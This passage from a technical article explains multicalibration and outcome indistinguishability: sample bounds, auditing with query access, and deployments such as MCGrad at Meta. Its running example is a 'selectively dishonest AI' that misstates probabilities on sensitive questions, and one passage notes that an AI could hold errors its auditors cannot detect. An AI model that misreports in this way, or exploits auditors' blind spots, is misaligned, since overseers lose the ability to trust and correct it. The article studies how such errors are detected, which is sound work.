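For classes this large, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues turned the search into a known problem called weak agnostic learning. Each group is represented by a rule c that gives +1 to cases in the group and −1 to all others. Every case has a label y between −1 and 1, and the correlation between a rule and the labels is the average of c(x)·y. If some rule in the class has a correlation above ρ with the labels, a weak agnostic learner with parameters ρ and τ, where τ is no larger than ρ, returns a function with a correlation above τ.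 That function doesn't have to be one of the groups' rules. The learner is called agnostic because nobody assumes that any rule explains the labels well, and weak because the function it returns may be only slightly better than chance.

The search for violations at a stated value v labels each case that receives v with half its error, (v − outcome)/2, and every other case with 0. For the dishonest AI at 10%, a question whose answer is yes gets −0.45 and one whose answer is no gets 0.05. The rule for sensitive questions has a correlation of −0.08 with these labels, which matches the weighted error of the sensitive group. The learner looks for positive correlations, so the search also runs on the labels with their signs reversed. For any function the learner returns, moving the stated probabilities a small step in the direction the function indicates lowers the Brier score.

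There is no general way around this learning problem, because multicalibration on a class of groups is at least as hard as weak agnostic learning on that class. Given a method for producing multicalibrated predictors, one can train a predictor on any set of labels and use the sign of its output as the function a weak agnostic learner must return.

Computer scientists believe that searching for a miscalibrated group is hard when the class of groups is rich. Suppose a cipher with a secret key determines the outcomes. Anyone who has the key can compute them with a small circuit, so the cases whose outcome is yes form a group in the class defined by all small circuits. A predictor that states 50% for every case is off by 50 percentage points on this group, but a search that found any rule correlated with the outcomes would break the cipher. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that, under standard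 cryptographic assumptions, the running time must in the worst case grow as some power of the number of groups. An auditor can still use an ordinary learning method for the search, but it may miss a violation.

### Reusing the data

The proof that patching lowers the Brier score uses the true rate r, but in practice we have to estimate r from a sample. If the estimate is off by e, the patch replaces a squared error of g² with one of e², and the expected Brier score on new cases falls by m(g² − e²). The patch therefore helps only if the gap g is larger than the sampling error e. Observed rates in small sets are noisy, so patching those sets can easily raise the Brier score.

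Searching for the largest gaps among thousands of small sets makes this worse, because those gaps are often due to chance. If the sets are fixed in advance, the amount of data needed to estimate all their rates accurately at once grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets. This works for multiaccuracy, where the sets are the groups themselves. In multicalibration the sets aren't fixed in advance, because they also depend on the current stated values, which depend on earlier patches made with the same data.

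Collecting a fresh sample for every patch would solve the problem but require a lot of data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead restrict how the procedure uses a single sample. The procedure submits a set of cases and its current guess at their rate. If the guess is close to the rate in the sample, it learns only that the guess is close enough. Otherwise, it receives an approximate rate. Random noise in the replies ensures that no single case can noticeably affect them, a property called differential privacy. Existing theorems guarantee that replies with this property also hold for new cases. The method saves data because "close enough" replies reveal very little about the sample, and the limit on the number of patches also limits the number of other replies.

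The methods that need the least data use each case only once. They fix a forecasting rule before using the next case's outcome, so an outcome cannot influence the forecast it tests. This approach comes from online forecasting algorithms, which need no model of the data.

### How many outcomes it takes

Let ε be the acceptable multicalibration error. For average calibration alone, the number of outcomes needed grows as 1/ε², because a predictor can estimate the overall rate of yes outcomes and state it every time, which is base-rate answering. The growth rate is the same for any fixed number of groups, because the predictor can estimate and state one rate for each pattern of group membership.

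The original bound for multicalibration was much higher. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needed a number of outcomes proportional to log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5), with α and γ as before. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* converts their guarantee into the error measure used here and obtains about 1/ε⁷. Later algorithms reduced the exponent to four and then to three. In April 2026, the same paper proved that three is the lowest possible exponent once the number of groups is allowed to grow, even very slowly, as ε shrinks.

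Collina and colleagues attribute the extra factor of 1/ε to the number of tests a predictor must pass. Suppose each test checks whether a weighted average of the errors is close to zero. With n outcomes, a single average is typically off by about 1/√n, and the worst of T averages by about √(log T / n). Passing T tests to within ε therefore takes about (log T)/ε² outcomes.

Multicalibration contains far more tests than it has groups. A group's error is a sum of absolute values, one for each stated value. An absolute value is the larger of a number and its negative, so the sum equals the largest total that one can get by putting a plus or a minus in front of each term. With K stated values there are 2ᴷ ways to choose the signs, and each is a separate test. A predictor needs about 1/ε stated values, since rounding more coarsely would itself cause errors larger than ε. The logarithm of the number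 of tests is therefore about 1/ε plus the logarithm of the number of groups, which gives

(1/ε + log(number of groups)) / ε²

This argument shows how many outcomes are enough. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that no method can succeed with fewer, using the previous section's example of cases in a row along which the true probability rises. There are about m = 1/ε kinds of case, and a hidden code shifts each probability by an amount of order 1/m. With the groups in this example, a multicalibrated predictor must be so close to the true probabilities that the code can be recovered from its answers. Detecting a shift of 1/m in one probability takes about m² outcomes, so detecting the shifts in all m probabilities takes about m³.

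Adding groups increases the number of outcomes needed by comparatively little. At ε = 0.005, 1/ε is 200, while the natural logarithm of the number of groups is about 7 for a thousand groups and 14 for a million. The number rises much faster with the number of possible answers. Collina and colleagues report that questions with k possible answers require about 1/ε^(k+1) outcomes. The table compares these rates at ε = 0.005, the tolerance that the auditor in the previous section needed to protect the sensitive questions. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the last column is useful only for comparing the rows.

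| Task | Outcomes needed | Increase when ε is halved | At ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average calibration, or a fixed number of groups | 1/ε² | 4 times | 40,000 |
| Multicalibration, best possible | 1/ε³ | 8 times | 8 million |
| Multicalibration with four possible answers | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times | 320 billion |
| Multicalibration with the 2018 algorithm | 1/ε⁷ | 128 times | 12.8 quadrillion |

Predicting several features of an outcome at once takes a similar number of samples. Variance, as noted earlier, cannot be multicalibrated by itself. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, point out that it can be if the mean is predicted alongside it, because cases with different means then no longer share a prediction. Predicting k linked quantities of this kind takes about 1/ε^(k+2) samples, so the mean, variance and skewness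 together also require about 1/ε⁵.

*Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) proves that a weaker guarantee, calibration overall and multiaccuracy on the groups, requires fewer observed outcomes than full multicalibration unless the number of groups is enormous.

These are worst-case rates for learning a whole predictor to high precision, but catching a gross error takes far less data. If an AI states 10% on every sensitive question and the answer to nine of the first ten turns out to be yes, the AI is almost certainly wrong. If 10% were correct, the chance of nine or more yeses in ten would be about one in 110 million.

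### Giving the same answer twice

The first algorithms to need only about 1/ε³ outcomes produced randomised predictors, which can give different probabilities when asked the same question twice. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, object that two identical people can receive different predictions and that randomness makes a predictor harder to audit. The best deterministic methods before theirs needed about 1/ε⁶ outcomes.

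Fixing a randomised predictor's choices in advance doesn't always keep it calibrated. In one example, two questions are equally common, and the answer is always no to one and always yes to the other. The predictor gives the probability of yes as either 1/3 or 2/3. It predicts 1/3 two times out of three on the "no" question, and 2/3 two times out of three on the "yes" question. The answer is then yes a third of the time when it predicts 1/3 and two thirds of the time when it predicts 2/3, so it is perfectly calibrated. But if it must always give the same prediction for the same question and can use only these two values, its ECE is at least 1/6.

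When every question is rare, the errors from fixing the randomised predictor's choices average out over many questions. For a very common question, one can measure the rate of yes directly. The difficulty comes from questions in between, which are too common for the errors to average out and too rare for an accurate measurement, and there can be many of them. Noarov and Roth handle these by computing a confidence interval for each question's rate, which narrows as the question appears more often in the data. The randomised predictor may only state values near this interval, so its possible values for a common question are close together and fixing its choice adds little error. The resulting deterministic predictor needs about 1/ε³ outcomes, so randomness reduces the data needed for full multicalibration by at most constant and logarithmic factors. Under the weaker standard of *Calibrated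 Multiaccuracy*, randomised predictors do need less data than deterministic ones.

Noarov and Roth's algorithm still goes through the groups one by one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* considers classes too large for this, where the algorithm can only call a learning method that returns the group that best fits a given set of weighted cases. The VC dimension of the class, d, is the largest number of cases that its groups can split in every possible way. About d/ε³ outcomes are enough for this algorithm, compared with 1/ε³ + d/ε² with unlimited time to go through the class. The best earlier methods that relied on such calls needed about 1/ε⁷.

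### Auditing a finished predictor

An auditor who receives a finished predictor has to estimate its multicalibration error from data not used to build it. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* shows that this can be harder than building a multicalibrated predictor. For some classes of groups, an efficient algorithm can learn a multicalibrated predictor, but even approximating the error of a given predictor is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no efficient algorithm for it.

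The auditor looks for the one group whose errors add up to the largest total over all stated values. The predictor may be too high on that group at some values and too low at others, so the auditor must again choose a sign for each value. With ten stated values there are 1,024 sign patterns, and the auditor can run a separate search for each. With 100 values there are too many patterns to search. Swap multicalibration is a practical alternative because it treats each stated value separately and so needs only two searches per value. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a predictor with a small swap error also passes the ordinary test.

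Another problem is that ECE can jump when the answers hardly change, as in the earlier example where the dishonest AI moved from 10% to 10.1% on the sensitive questions. Researchers have therefore proposed measuring the distance to calibration, the smallest average change in the answers that would make a predictor perfectly calibrated. In that example the distance is at most 0.0001, because it is enough to change the answers to 100 of the 1,000 questions by 0.1 percentage points.

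Derhake, Devic and colleagues, in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, tried to extend this idea to many groups and found that the two obvious ways fail. The medical and legal questions illustrate both failures. If the groups are the two subjects and the two languages, without the extra group for English medicine, an AI that states 50% for everything is perfectly multicalibrated, so its distance to multicalibration is zero. But if the true rate for English medical questions is 20.1% instead of 20%, the averages for medicine and for English become 50.05%, while those for law and Spanish stay at 50%. No set of answers near 50% then satisfies all four groups, because the answer for English legal questions would have to be 50.05% to match the other English questions and 50% to match the other legal ones. The only multicalibrated answers are the true rates, which are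 about 30 points away, so the distance jumps from 0 to about 0.3. An auditor can't be certain from any finite sample that a rate is exactly 20%, so nobody can reliably measure this distance.

The other approach is to compute the distance to calibration separately for each group, weight each distance by group size, and report the largest. This measure changes only slightly when the true rates change slightly, but it can be misleading. In the same example it is 0.00025, because a change of 0.05 points is enough to calibrate either medicine or English alone. A reader could conclude that the AI needs only a small adjustment, but the nearest multicalibrated predictor is 30 points away.

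Derhake and colleagues propose smoothing the distance to multicalibration so that isolated coincidences in the true rates no longer affect it. They prove that the smoothed distance is equivalent to the distance to a predictor calibrated on all intersections of the groups. In the example, these intersections are the four combinations of subject and language. The AI's smoothed distance is about 0.3 whether the rate is 20% or 20.1%. The smoothed distance is therefore a stricter measure than multicalibration on the original four groups, which the AI passed when the rate was exactly 20%. It may also need much more data, since k groups can have as many as 2ᵏ intersections.

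## What does outcome indistinguishability add?

Multicalibration compares stated probabilities with observed rates, one group at a time, while outcome indistinguishability (OI) compares simulated outcomes with real ones. If an AI gives a question a 10% chance of yes, anyone can simulate an answer by drawing "yes" with probability 10%. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proposes accepting a predictor when no observer in a chosen class can tell its simulated outcomes from the real ones. Cryptographers judge imitations of randomness in the same way. People can check this even when they can never observe the true probability, as with a single patient or a single day's weather.

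### The game

A distinguisher is a procedure that receives a case and an outcome and either accepts or rejects the pair. The case x is always a real one. The outcome is either the real one, y, or a simulated one, ỹ, which is yes with probability f(x). The predictor f satisfies OI with tolerance ε if, for every distinguisher A in the class,

| Pr[A accepts (x, y)] − Pr[A accepts (x, ỹ)] | ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the distinguisher's advantage.

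Take the 1,000 questions again, and a distinguisher that accepts when the question is sensitive and the outcome is yes. Ninety of the 1,000 real pairs meet this condition, so it accepts 9% of real samples. The selectively dishonest AI gives the 100 sensitive questions a 10% chance of yes, so on average ten simulated pairs meet the condition, or 1%. The advantage is 0.08. Other distinguishers do better or worse:

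| The distinguisher accepts | Real outcomes | Simulated from the base-rate AI | Simulated from the selectively dishonest AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any yes | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Sensitive and yes | 9% | 1.4% | 1% |
| Easy and yes | 0% | 11.2% | 8% |
| Toss-up and yes | 5% | 1.4% | 5% |
| Sensitive and yes, or easy and no | 89% | 70.2% | 73% |

An advantage of 0.08 is small for a single sample but grows with more samples. If a pair is equally likely to be real or simulated, someone who calls it real only when the distinguisher accepts it will be right 54% of the time. With 100 pairs, all real or all simulated, the distinguisher accepts about nine if they are real and about one if they are simulated. Calling them real when it accepts at least four is right about 98% of the time. Dwork and colleagues prove a limit on this gain. If distinguishers can query the predictor and have real samples for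 comparison, seeing n pairs multiplies the best possible advantage by at most n. A predictor that must withstand auditors with 100 samples therefore needs a tolerance 100 times smaller for single samples.

The predictor only has to make a distinguisher accept its samples at the same rate as real ones, whether that rate is 9% or 90%. Suppose a distinguisher sees many samples, estimates the rate of yes in two groups, and accepts more often the closer the two rates are. The predictor must then reproduce the real difference between the groups, even if that difference is zero. By contrast, forecasting researchers have mostly studied tests that every correct forecaster passes, and a forecaster that knows nothing can pass those tests too.

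### How large an advantage can be

Let q(x) be the true probability of yes. Swapping the real outcome for a simulated one changes the chance of yes from q(x) to f(x) and nothing else. The swap therefore matters only for cases where the distinguisher treats yes and no differently:

advantage = | E[(q(x) − f(x)) · (A(x, yes) − A(x, no))] |

Here A(x, yes) is 1 if the distinguisher accepts case x with a yes and 0 if it rejects it. The second factor is 1, 0 or −1, so no advantage can exceed the average distance between the stated and the true probability. A distinguisher reaches this limit if it accepts only yes where the stated probability is too low and only no where it is too high. The distinguisher in the last row of the table does this for the selectively dishonest AI, and its advantage of 0.16 equals that AI's average distance from the true probability.

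If the class contained every conceivable distinguisher, OI would amount to knowing the true probabilities. In *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) argue that a smaller class can be useful. They give the example of a self-driving car that must judge whether something is blocking the road. With limited data, a 1% error rate may be the best achievable, and those errors might all involve parked vehicles, which is serious, or all involve leaves. If the distinguishers in the class detect large obstructions, a small advantage guarantees few serious errors. They would sometimes prefer a predictor with an average error of 0.2 and a maximum advantage of 0.01 to one where both are 0.1.

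### Four levels of access

The definition doesn't specify what else the distinguisher may look at. Dwork and colleagues describe four levels of access, using the example of a medical board auditing a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years after a treatment. The board receives patients' files, each with a real or a simulated outcome.

At the first level, no-access OI, the board sees only the files and the outcomes. At the second, sample-access OI, it also sees the probability the program stated for each patient in the sample. At the third, oracle-access OI, it can query the program about any patient, including invented ones. For example, it might change one measurement in a file and see how the estimate changes. At the fourth, code-access OI, the board can read the program itself.

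Each level is at least as strict as the one before, because a distinguisher can ignore any access the new level adds. The second level is strictly harder to pass than the first, as shown by the earlier example of a group in which half the cases have a 30% chance of yes, the other half have 70%, and the predictor swaps them. A distinguisher that accepts every yes in this group has no advantage, since half the outcomes are yes in both the real and simulated samples. But one that accepts only when the stated probability is 70% and the outcome is yes accepts 35% of simulated samples from the group and 15% of real ones.

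### Why the first two levels are familiar

The first level is multiaccuracy in another form. For any group S, build the distinguisher that accepts when the case is in S and the outcome is yes. By the formula above, its advantage is

| E[1{x ∈ S} · (q(x) − f(x))] |

This is the multiaccuracy error on S, weighted by the group's share of all cases.

The translation also works in reverse, because any distinguisher defines two groups: the cases it would accept if the outcome were yes, and those it would accept if the outcome were no. The distinguisher's advantage is at most the sum of the predictor's weighted errors on the two groups, so if each error is at most ε/2, the advantage is at most ε.

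For multicalibration, the distinguishers must also take the stated value as input. The distinguisher for a group S and a value v accepts when the case is in S, the stated value is v, and the outcome is yes. Its advantage is the weighted calibration error of S at v. A single distinguisher can also add up the errors at all values. For cases in S, it accepts a yes at values that are too low for the group and a no at values that are too high. Its advantage is the group's total multicalibration error, as defined earlier.

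Dwork and colleagues measure errors relative to the size of each set, which requires a much smaller tolerance. Suppose the error must stay below α in every group with at least a share γ of the cases, and the predictor uses K stated values. Keeping every advantage below α²γ/K is then enough. With α and γ both 0.1 and ten stated values, this bound is 0.0001. In the other direction, they turn each distinguisher into groups, one for each pair of outcome and stated value, containing the cases the distinguisher accepts with that pair. Checking whether a case belongs to such a group takes about as much computation as running the distinguisher.

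At these two levels, OI adds no new requirement, but it offers another way to choose the class of groups. An auditor who can't list the groups that matter may still be able to say which procedures a sceptic could run, and the translation converts those procedures into groups. The upper two levels have no such counterpart in multicalibration.

### Building a predictor that passes

One algorithm works at all four levels. It starts by giving every case a 50% probability of yes and looks for a distinguisher whose advantage exceeds ε. If there is none, it stops. Otherwise it adjusts the probabilities by half the advantage. If the distinguisher accepts real samples more often than simulated ones, the algorithm raises the probability for cases the distinguisher would accept only with a yes and lowers it for cases it would accept only with a no. If the distinguisher accepts simulated samples more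 often, the algorithm does the reverse. It keeps the results between 0 and 1 and searches again.

If the algorithm started from the selectively dishonest AI and found the distinguisher for "sensitive and yes", it would raise the probability for the sensitive questions by 0.04, from 10% to 14%. A patch would move it straight to 90%. The small step is safe for any distinguisher, even one whose accepted cases have very different true probabilities. Every step lowers the average squared distance from the truth by at least three quarters of the squared advantage. That distance starts at no more than 0.25, so the algorithm takes at most 1/(3ε²) steps, or 133 for ε = 0.05.

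At the upper levels, the distinguishers have access to the predictor, which seems circular because the predictor hasn't been built yet. The algorithm avoids this by giving them access to the current version. It uses each failure to improve the predictor and stops when a version passes.

The number of steps is the same at every level, but the size of the finished predictor varies. Dwork and colleagues measure size by the number of logic gates in a circuit. Let s be the size of the distinguishers, b the number of queries each can make, and d the number of bits that describe a case. The table omits constant factors, including those in the exponents.

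| Level of access | Equivalent standard | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | Multiaccuracy | s/ε² |
| Stated probabilities | Multicalibration | s/ε² |
| Queries | None | s · b^(1/ε²) |
| Code | None | d^(2^(1/ε²)) |

At the first two levels, each step adds one or two copies of a distinguisher to the predictor's circuit. At the query level, the distinguisher's circuit must contain a copy of the current predictor for every query. With ten queries and two runs of the distinguisher per step, the new predictor contains 21 copies of the old one, so five steps multiply the predictor's size by about four million.

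The figure for code assumes distinguishers whose computation may grow polynomially with the program's length. If the computation grows only as the square root of the length, a predictor of size about s/ε⁴ is enough. None of these sizes depends on how complicated the real world is.

The data requirement is milder. With a fresh sample for every step, the algorithm needs a number of outcomes proportional to the logarithm of the number of distinguishers, divided by ε⁴. For the first level, Hu and colleagues replace that logarithm with the fat-shattering dimension, a relative of the VC dimension that ignores differences below a set margin. Even some infinite classes then need only finitely many outcomes. Prior knowledge can also reduce the data needed. If we already knew that the answer to every easy question is no, distinguishers that look only at easy questions would require no data.

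### Borrowing the predictor's computation

Dwork and colleagues use the problem of counting cliques to give evidence that the huge size of the predictors at the query level isn't just the result of a wasteful algorithm. In a network of n people, a clique of size k is a set of k people who all know one another. Computer scientists believe that the time needed to count these cliques grows as n raised to a power proportional to k, so each increase in k makes the problem much harder.

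If you can already count smaller cliques, you can use a shortcut to count larger ones. For cliques of four, you count the triangles among each person's acquaintances, since each triangle forms a clique of four with that person. Adding up these counts includes every clique once for each of its four members, so you divide the total by four. Among five people who all know one another, for example, each person's four acquaintances form four triangles. The total is 20, which gives five cliques of four.

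In a hypothetical world, each case consists of a network and a clique size, and a yes-or-no fact about the number of cliques of that size determines the outcome. The first distinguisher handles the triangle cases, where the clique size is three. It counts the triangles and accepts if the outcome is correct. Real outcomes are always correct, so a predictor can pass only by getting nearly all the triangle cases right.

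The second distinguisher checks cliques of four by querying the predictor about the triangles among each person's acquaintances and adding up the answers, so it doesn't have to count the cliques from scratch. Any predictor that passed the first distinguisher answers these queries well, and to pass the second it must also get the cliques of four right. The third distinguisher queries the predictor about cliques of four to check cliques of five, and so on up to size k.

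Each distinguisher takes only about n³ steps, because the predictor does the hard computation. But a predictor that passes all of them can count cliques of size k, which by assumption takes far longer. Queries let the auditor use the predictor's own answers to check it on a harder problem.

A predictor may still pass while getting a few cases wrong, and a distinguisher might happen to query exactly those. A known method fixes this by turning a question about one network into questions about several random-looking networks and combining the answers, so that occasional errors don't affect the final result.

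The result depends on the unproven belief about counting cliques. Dwork and colleagues also prove a version under a weaker assumption in complexity theory, but it covers only much smaller advantages and a world whose outcomes nobody could compute efficiently.

### The case for query access

Institutions that use risk scores often let outsiders see past predictions and outcomes but not query the program. This restriction provably matters in the world of cliques. A predictor of modest size passes every efficient distinguisher that sees only cases, outcomes and stated probabilities. But if k is large, a predictor of that size cannot count the larger cliques, and auditors with the same computing power could expose it through queries. Dwork and colleagues conclude that where courts rely on such tools, auditors should at least be able to query them.

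Querying the program gives auditors extra power because they can choose queries in response to the case at hand. Suppose instead that they may query it without limit, but only before they see the sample, and can keep only a short summary of what they learned. For each possible summary, we can add an ordinary second-level distinguisher with that summary built in, and a predictor that satisfies OI for this longer list of distinguishers also withstands the auditors. A single inspection before deployment is therefore a poor substitute for continuing access.

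It is less clear how far this result applies to real audits. The proof shows that queries are necessary in one artificial world, where the answers to different cases depend on one another in a very orderly way. It doesn't estimate how often queries would expose a faulty medical or legal tool, and it assumes that the program answers the auditor exactly as it answers everyone else. Still, the proof establishes that even the best analysis of past records cannot always make up for the lack of queries. The medical board's altered patient files are a practical example of what queries allow.

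### Wrong models that nobody can refute

A predictor can satisfy OI at every level and still be far from the true probability in every case. Suppose that half of all cases are certain to be yes and the other half certain to be no, but that no efficient procedure can tell from a case's description which half it belongs to. The outcomes then look random to any observer with limited computing power, so a predictor that states 50% for every case satisfies OI. Each prediction is off by 50 percentage points, but efficient auditors cannot detect the error even if they read the predictor's code and see any feasible number of outcomes.

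Dwork and colleagues point out that their constructions can be read as good news, since people can build predictors that withstand very powerful scrutiny, or as a warning that a learner can produce an incorrect model that efficient inspection cannot detect. The warning matters for honesty if an AI can tell the two halves apart and its auditors cannot.

A stronger standard would compare the stated probabilities themselves with the true ones. "Outcome Indistinguishability" considers this standard under the name prediction indistinguishability. The distinguisher would always receive the real outcome, together with either the true probability or the stated one. Suppose it rejects with a probability equal to the gap between the number it receives and the outcome. If the outcomes are fully determined, the true probabilities are all 0 or 1 and it never rejects them, while it rejects the stated ones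 at a rate equal to their average distance from the truth. The predictor would therefore have to be nearly perfect to pass even this one simple distinguisher. Nobody could run the comparison anyway, because nobody has the true probabilities.

### Adding information about the cases

Sometimes a predictor is limited by missing information rather than computing power. A full genome identifies almost every person uniquely, but it doesn't reveal whether someone will repay a loan. A predictor that uses only genomes could pass every distinguisher that also uses only genomes, but fail against one that can also use the applicants' bank records.

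Dwork and colleagues therefore suggest adding detail to the descriptions of the cases over time. The developer collects new data that includes the added details, starts from the existing predictor, adds distinguishers that can use those details, and continues running the same algorithm. For example, the selectively dishonest AI's 10% passes as long as nothing in the auditor's records separates sensitive questions from easy ones. Once somebody labels the sensitive questions, the distinguisher "sensitive and yes" has an advantage of 0.08, and the algorithm starts correcting the predictor.

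The corrections can't go on forever, because each one brings the predictor closer to the truth by at least a minimum amount, whichever description of the cases prompted it. The earlier limit on the number of steps therefore covers all the enrichments together. But somebody has to think of the missing detail and collect it, often by hand, and the limit doesn't help them decide which detail to look for.

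### More than two possible outcomes

OI extends easily to outcomes other than yes and no, because outcomes can be simulated from any kind of forecast. The predictor states a probability for each possible outcome, and the simulation draws one outcome using those probabilities. Dwork and colleagues use this in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* to define multicalibration for any finite number of outcomes. Their definition uses three facts about a case: whether it belongs to a given group, what the predictor stated, and what happened. A predictor meets the standard if, for every group, the joint distribution of these three facts hardly changes when simulated outcomes replace real ones.

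The number of samples needed rises steeply with the number of outcomes, ℓ. An earlier algorithm required a number proportional to (ℓ/ε)^(4ℓ) times the logarithm of the number of groups. A newer algorithm reduces this to that logarithm plus (1/ε)^ℓ, leaving out smaller factors. This is a great improvement for a question with four possible answers, but it is useless for a language model that chooses its next word from 50,000 candidates. The intermediate conditions between multiaccuracy and multicalibration require far fewer samples. For any fixed one of them, the number grows only with powers of the natural logarithm of ℓ, which is about 11 for 50,000 candidates.

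### Generated text and other rich outputs

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, extend OI to predictors that generate text, rainfall maps and other complex outcomes. Cases arrive one after another. For each case, the algorithm receives the available information, outputs a probability distribution over outcomes, and then receives the actual outcome. The outcomes may come from any source, including an adversary. Distinguishers may now return any number, not just accept or reject. Farina and Perdomo compare each distinguisher's average on the real outcomes with its average on outcomes drawn from the predicted distributions.

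After T steps, the gap between the two averages is at most a constant divided by √T. Chance alone would produce a gap of about this size even if the stated distributions were exactly right. The class of distinguishers can be infinite, provided they are functions built from a kernel, a measure of similarity between cases. The paper claims to give the first efficient method that achieves this for outcomes other than yes and no.

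Their method treats forecasting as a game. At each step it picks a distribution that keeps the distinguishers' averages close whatever the outcome. This is feasible because the distinguishers are smooth. Ordinary calibration adds up the absolute errors at each stated value. For outcomes with many dimensions, the number of steps it requires grows exponentially or faster as ε shrinks, whereas this version requires about 1/ε².

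Their text example concerns the next token, the word or piece of a word that follows a given passage. A fixed embedding, such as the internal representation from an already trained language model, turns the passage so far into a list of numbers. Each distinguisher gives every possible next token a score that is a weighted sum of these numbers, and returns the score of the token it receives. Let W be the table of weights, ‖W‖ the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and G the largest squared length of an embedding. Then

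gap between the averages ≤ 4 · ‖W‖ · √(G/T)

For example, suppose embeddings have length at most 1, and one of an embedding's numbers is 1 for medical passages and 0 for all others. A distinguisher can then return 1 when the passage is medical and the next token is "not", and 0 otherwise. Over a million tokens, the real frequency of this event differs from the frequency implied by the stated probabilities by at most 0.004. The bound doesn't depend directly on the size of the vocabulary.

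However, a bound of 0.004 is too loose for rare events. If "not" follows a medical passage once in every 10,000 tokens, a predictor that always gave this event zero probability would be off by only 0.0001, which the bound allows. T would have to be 160 billion tokens for the bound to guarantee this frequency to within a tenth of its value. The guarantee is therefore weak for small groups, as it is in multicalibration.

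The guarantee also applies only when the algorithm continues a real passage and then receives the real next token. A language model writing on its own continues its own earlier output, and this example doesn't test the whole passages that result. The distinguishers compare the model with the text it learns from, not with the facts. If that text contains false medical claims, a model that passes must give them the probability with which they occur there.

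The embedding is fixed in advance, so none of the distinguishers can detect a distinction that it doesn't contain. The distinguishers in this example also don't use the stated distribution, so the example is a version of the first level of access. The general theorem for outcomes from a finite list allows distinguishers that have access to the whole stated distribution.

Farina and Perdomo stress that a stated distribution can pass and still be very different from the real one. In their example, an algorithm states a joint distribution of rainfall across the 50 US states each day. The distinguishers compare average rainfall in each state, and how rainfall in pairs of states varies together, with linear functions of the weather data. A good forecast must reflect, for instance, that a storm in Massachusetts probably reaches Rhode Island too. Yet the distribution that passes contains only 51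 possible rainfall patterns. The class of distinguishers does not include a check of whether the day's real pattern is among those 51, which would almost always reveal the difference.

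## Does multicalibration help on real data and with language models?

Multicalibration helps when a predictor makes large errors on identifiable groups, and many ordinary prediction systems make few such errors. Hansen, Devic and colleagues compared methods on nine datasets in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024). Five were tables about people, covering income, bank marketing, credit default, mortgages and medical spending. Two contained text and two contained images. The models ranged from simple decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. For each dataset, they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women or online comments that mention Muslims, and measured the calibration error in the worst-calibrated group.

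They compared ordinary training with two kinds of correction applied after training. One was standard recalibration, such as Platt scaling, which passes every prediction through the same S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. The other was a multicalibration algorithm, either the patching procedure or a newer family of methods. Across more than 45,000 runs of the multicalibration algorithms, simple neural networks trained on tables gained nothing from multicalibration in their worst group. It could help models that were badly calibrated to begin with, and large image and language models. Standard recalibration sometimes did nearly as well with much less computing.

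Ordinary training may be enough because every patch lowers the Brier score. If training minimises that score or a similar one, and the model is flexible enough to express a patch's correction, training should already have made that correction. Hansen and colleagues cite theoretical results that also suggest this.

Patching also takes data away from training. A neural network often fits its training cases so closely that every group looks calibrated on them, so developers need fresh cases to find the remaining errors. Hansen and colleagues tried setting aside different shares of the training data, starting at 5%. They found that the algorithms overfitted easily and gave results that depended heavily on the settings.

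### Multicalibration at Meta

In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe the largest deployment of multicalibration they know of. Meta uses it on hundreds of models that make over a million predictions per second. They say other companies have rarely adopted it because engineers struggle to list the groups they want to protect, the older algorithms become slow when there are many groups, and a correction can make a working model worse.

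MCGrad needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method that adds many small decision trees, each reducing the error left by those before it. The trees receive the features and the current stated probability, so they can find errors that occur only in one group and one range of probabilities. The corrections change the stated probabilities, so MCGrad repeats the process with the new ones. It stops when another round would increase the error on held-out data. If the first round would increase it, MCGrad leaves the original predictor unchanged.

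Tax and colleagues tested it on 11 public datasets against three other methods: isotonic regression, which fits one rising curve to all predictions; the original patching algorithm; and the method from *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), which fits boosted trees once to a given list of groups. They used Guy and colleagues' measure of multicalibration error, which compares each group's error with the amount expected by chance. The table gives the average reduction in this error.

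| Correction | Groups generated automatically | Short list of chosen groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Boosted trees on listed groups | 11.9% | 51% |
| Original patching algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |

The older multicalibration methods did much better on the groups they were given than on others. For the automatically generated groups, the patching algorithm increased the error on four of the 11 datasets. MCGrad did about as well on the given groups as the best of the methods that received them, even though MCGrad received only the features that define those groups.

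These gains look very different from Hansen and colleagues' results, partly because the two studies started with different predictors. Tax and colleagues started with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and so misses many interactions between them, leaving more for a later correction to fix. The medical spending data covered only about 11,000 people and showed little evidence of miscalibration to begin with, and MCGrad reduced the error there by only 2.8%.

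The live tests are more informative because the models were already in use. Meta compared MCGrad with Platt scaling on 27 models, and MCGrad did significantly better on 24. The predicted probabilities often improved only slightly. For the three models with exact Brier scores available, the scores improved by 0.45%, 1.56% and 7.24%.

On another platform, Tax and colleagues evaluated 120 models with and without MCGrad. ECE improved on 86% of them, and the median change was a 54% fall. Log loss, a strictly proper score based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, improved on 88.7%, with a median fall of 1.4%. Both are overall measures, so they don't show how much the worst group improved.

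MCGrad never made performance worse on the public datasets, but it sometimes did at Meta. In the worst tenth of a second set of 65 models, ECE rose by at least 26%. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and found mostly mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as training and test cases that clearly came from different populations. Checking a correction on held-out data protects a model only if those data resemble the cases it will be used on later.

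### Medical risk scores

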